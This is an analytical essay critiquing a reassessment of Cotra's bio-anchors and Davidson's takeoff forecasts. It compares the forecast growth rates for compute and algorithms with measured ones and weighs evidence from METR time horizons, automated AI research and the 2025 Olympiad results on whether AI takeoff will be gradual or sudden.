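Alexander's comparison of growth rates needs some correction. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year and that it actually improved 10.7-fold. The rates he lists for them multiply to only about 2.4-fold. But Cotra used those rates for the years after 2025, and she had expected spending to rise much faster before then. She thought someone would probably complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and spending would have to grow about 2.2-fold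 a year to go from there to $1 billion in five years.

| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold | About 2.6-fold |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold |
| Physical compute | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold to 4.6-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold | About 3-fold |
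| Effective compute | About 4-fold | About 2.5-fold | 11-fold to 14-fold |

Physical compute also grew because developers trained models for longer, a factor Cotra's model leaves out. In the fairer comparison, which covers 2020 to 2025, her forecast for physical compute was not far off, and most of her error came from algorithms. This supports Alexander's diagnosis.

He is less convincing when he says that Epoch AI's numbers move Davidson's forecast to 2030. He relies on a 2025 update of Davidson's model by John Crox. Crox assumed faster growth in compute and algorithms, which moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He also judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. On Davidson's curve, this lowers the training requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². Crox got a date of around 2030 only after adding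 this second change. Crox's evidence for the 2.5% was thin, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

### Whether the method deserves credit

Alexander thinks Cotra's approach held up well because compute did drive progress and AI improved along measurable trends. He says her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same date. He can't tell whether this shows that the method works or that she was lucky.

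He says that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is moving through tasks that take hours, and that this rules out Cotra's short-horizon anchor. This is mistaken because her horizon length concerns feedback during training, and an AI trained with a short horizon may still manage long tasks. Developers have also not come near the compute at which this anchor would fail. Epoch AI's summary puts its median requirement at about 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, with algorithms 243 times as efficient, is equivalent to only 2.4 × 10²⁸.

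The largest training runs have passed the lifetime anchor's median requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP without transforming the economy, so that anchor now looks less likely. This isn't decisive, because Cotra expected less room for algorithmic improvement if the requirement was that low, and she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

Cotra's comparisons of natural and human-made designs included kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander, who had missed this problem, quoted Schneider-Joseph in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone else had missed it too.

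Cotra reduced her compute requirement for each year after 2020, but if the same method would have produced the same number in 2000, there is no clear reason to start the reductions in 2020. Twenty years of algorithmic progress would cut the requirement by a factor of 256 at Cotra's middle rate, and by a factor of more than three billion at Epoch AI's rate. Correcting her rate therefore makes the choice of starting year matter much more, which weakens Alexander's claim that one bad input spoiled an otherwise sound forecast.

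One critic of Alexander's essay went further and argued that the method had never been connected to reality. Rough estimates work when each guess is only slightly wrong. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one guess has no bearing on the answer, the total error has no limit. The critic saw the nematodes in the evolution anchor as a sign of this problem. He imagined an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with a 10% chance that Christ returns and ends all work and another 10% chance that aliens arrive with advanced technology. The two extremes cancel out, but a sensible prime minister would stop trusting the 2.5% forecast too.

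The comparison shows why the stability of Cotra's median is poor evidence for her method. It is deliberately ridiculous, and Cotra had better reasons for including evolution than the comparison suggests.

The same critic disputed Alexander's claim that no new paradigm had appeared. Around 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which improves results by using more computation at the time of use. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The critic thought this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Another reader replied that it was a one-time gain worth about two years of progress, because long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

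Yudkowsky's prediction is too vague to settle whether long reasoning counts as a replacement for the old approach. It runs on the same kind of network, so it looks more like an extension, but Cotra's model has no input for it. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a different argument, that AI would arrive before 2050 either because existing methods succeeded quickly or because researchers would find better ones in the meantime. So far, the first seems to be happening.

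Two critics had identified the algorithmic forecast as the weak point long before. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted that little research supported it, though he put more emphasis on chip progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that she had used fixed values for some uncertain rates. If she had given even a modest probability to a threefold yearly gain, her model would have assigned a higher chance to transformative AI arriving in the early 2030s, which matters more to a funder than a change in the median.

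### Did social pressure choose the date?

Some readers suspected that using the right rate of algorithmic progress would not have improved the forecast. One suggested that Cotra might have changed other inputs until the date looked reasonable, without meaning to deceive anyone. He thought it suspicious that she later revised her forecast in the same direction as the people around her, and that she attributed the revision more to reflection and conversation than to events.

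Alexander answered that looking into the details had made him doubt this. He said the AlexNet study was the only one of its kind when Cotra wrote, so she had little freedom to choose a different rate. Cotra also considered a 2013 study by Grace of progress in six fields, so his claim is slightly too strong, but that study pointed to similar or slower progress. The reader replied that Cotra's 2022 revision contained about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of which was simply a faster algorithmic rate. She therefore had other ways in 2020 to reach an earlier date.

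The model was flexible enough for a preference to go unnoticed, but its errors show little sign of one. Cotra's spending forecast was slightly too high, which makes the date earlier, and her forecast of algorithmic progress followed the available evidence in the direction she said it did. If unconscious caution affected the forecast, it most likely did so through her decision to lower the measured rate, which moved the date by six years in the worked example.

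### Whether the median is already wrong

Strictly speaking, nobody can yet call Cotra's median false. She defined transformative AI by a tenfold rise in the world economy's growth rate, and nothing close to that has happened. Even if transformative AI arrived in 2029, that would be surprising but possible under her forecast, since she gave it an 8% chance.

Comparing Cotra's forecast with a rival one is more informative. Suppose a rival had given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, against Cotra's 8%. Its arrival by then would favour the rival by about six to one (50 ÷ 8), while its absence would favour Cotra by only 1.8 to one (92 ÷ 50).

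Critics have good reasons to find the appeal to Cotra's definition of transformative AI weak. People used the forecast to judge how long they had to prepare, and that time could run out before growth changes, as Kokotajlo had argued. Some have also argued that software could completely change society while the economy grew at an ordinary rate. The definition also had little influence on the calculated compute requirement, so appealing to it can't gain Cotra many extra years. In its 2022 summary, Epoch AI suspected that she would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition.

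Alexander says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but this describes the people he follows better than forecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed an expert panel in spring 2026, and its median date for AGI was still 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century and using a demanding definition. So the 2050s date has not clearly failed, although the growth rates used to produce it were wrong.

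### Davidson's takeoff forecast with newer numbers

Open Philanthropy describes Davidson's framework as one in which developers reach AGI by improving and scaling current methods, without discovering new paradigms. That premise has mostly held up to 2026. It is also hard to refute, because the framework counts every algorithmic improvement as an increase in effective compute. An analyst can convert a surprise such as long reasoning into effective compute afterwards, whether or not the model would have predicted it.

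Crox's update moves the start of takeoff ten years earlier, but takeoff still lasts a few years. With Davidson's original settings, AI becomes able to automate 20% of tasks in 2036 and all of them in about 2040. With the new settings, it reaches those points in 2026 and 2028 in the central case. Most of the acceleration comes at the end. Effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, and about three quarters of that growth happens in the year after full automation.

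Davidson's three-year estimate also looks less dramatic given the measured growth rates. At 10.7-fold a year, developers would cross his 10,000-fold gap in 3.9 years without help from AI, compared with 11 to 15 years on Cotra's trends. Crox doubted that developers could sustain the 10.7-fold rate much beyond 2030, because each leading company would then have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models.

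None of this tests the size of the gap, which is Davidson's most important assumption about takeoff. To test it, someone would have to measure what share of tasks AI can do as effective compute grows. Crox's central scenario forecasts that share for AI research, with AI able to automate about 10% of tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027.

Developers have begun to publish figures that can be compared with this. In February 2026, Alexander thought AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have an effect. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few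 days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Anthropic's 26% is close to Crox's 20%, but it measures work that AI leads under supervision, while Crox's figure measures work in which AI could replace people. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 20% takes two orders of magnitude of effective compute, or about two years at recent rates, but Anthropic's share rose by more than 19 percentage points in six months. If the measures were comparable, the gap would be much narrower than Davidson thought and takeoff much faster. A small improvement in reliability could also explain the rise, if it was enough to let staff hand over work that they previously had to direct step by step.

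### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the longest record for judging whether progress has been smooth. METR's January 2026 table lists three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

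According to Alexander, the size of training runs began to rise faster around 2010, and time horizons began to rise faster around 2024, when long reasoning arrived. These were changes in slope, not jumps in level like those AI Impacts looked for in other technologies. They show that a trend can steepen without warning, which a forecaster using Cotra's fixed rates or a straight line through past data would not have predicted.

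The measure has limits that matter for takeoff. It comes mainly from software tasks with clear success criteria, and a model that succeeds half the time may be useless for work where one mistake is serious. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in spring 2026, at 16 hours or more, and said its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. If a new model's horizon jumped from 16 hours to a month, METR's chart could not show the size of the jump.

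### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on few tests that would favour one of them before the end of the dispute, but one was the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

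The result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, so someone who had considered the two men equally reliable on this subject should now give him about a two-thirds chance of being the better guide. The gain is modest because he also thought the event unlikely.

The gold medal is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky was more open to large, unexpected gains, so his forecast partly reflects his view that progress is uneven. But a steady trend that both men underestimated could also have led to gold. The date when AI crossed the threshold isn't enough to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady climb that was faster than expected.

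### Why a smooth record leaves the dispute open

In Yudkowsky's original scenario, the feedback starts only once AI is better than people at designing AI, so both sides would expect years of steady improvement before that point.

Smooth progress up to 2026 is only weak evidence for gradual takeoff, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose smooth progress over this period had a 95% chance of happening if the gradualist view is right, and an 80% chance if the discontinuous view is right. Someone who started out undecided should then raise their probability of gradualism from 50% to 54%. The record is much stronger evidence against the prediction that scaling up existing networks would stop working, as Yudkowsky suspected of networks like GPT-3. That prediction was about methods, so he could be wrong about it and still be right about takeoff.

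The discontinuous view would be much harder to defend if AI did nearly all the research at a leading company for a year or more, and each new model still improved on the last by about as much as the trend suggested. The feedback that is supposed to cause a jump would then have been running without causing one. Growth in world output of 15% or 20% a year while AI was still too weak to overpower people would also be evidence against the view, because Christiano would have been right that weaker systems transform the world first.

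A single model far ahead of the trend would be evidence for a sudden takeoff, especially if its developers had used no more compute than for the previous one. A new method that took AI from assisting researchers to replacing them within one generation would also be evidence, since it would leave no period in which people could study systems of intermediate ability. By October 2026, researchers had observed neither. The best evidence against a sudden takeoff can appear only after AI has taken over most of its own development, when it would be too late to prepare for one.
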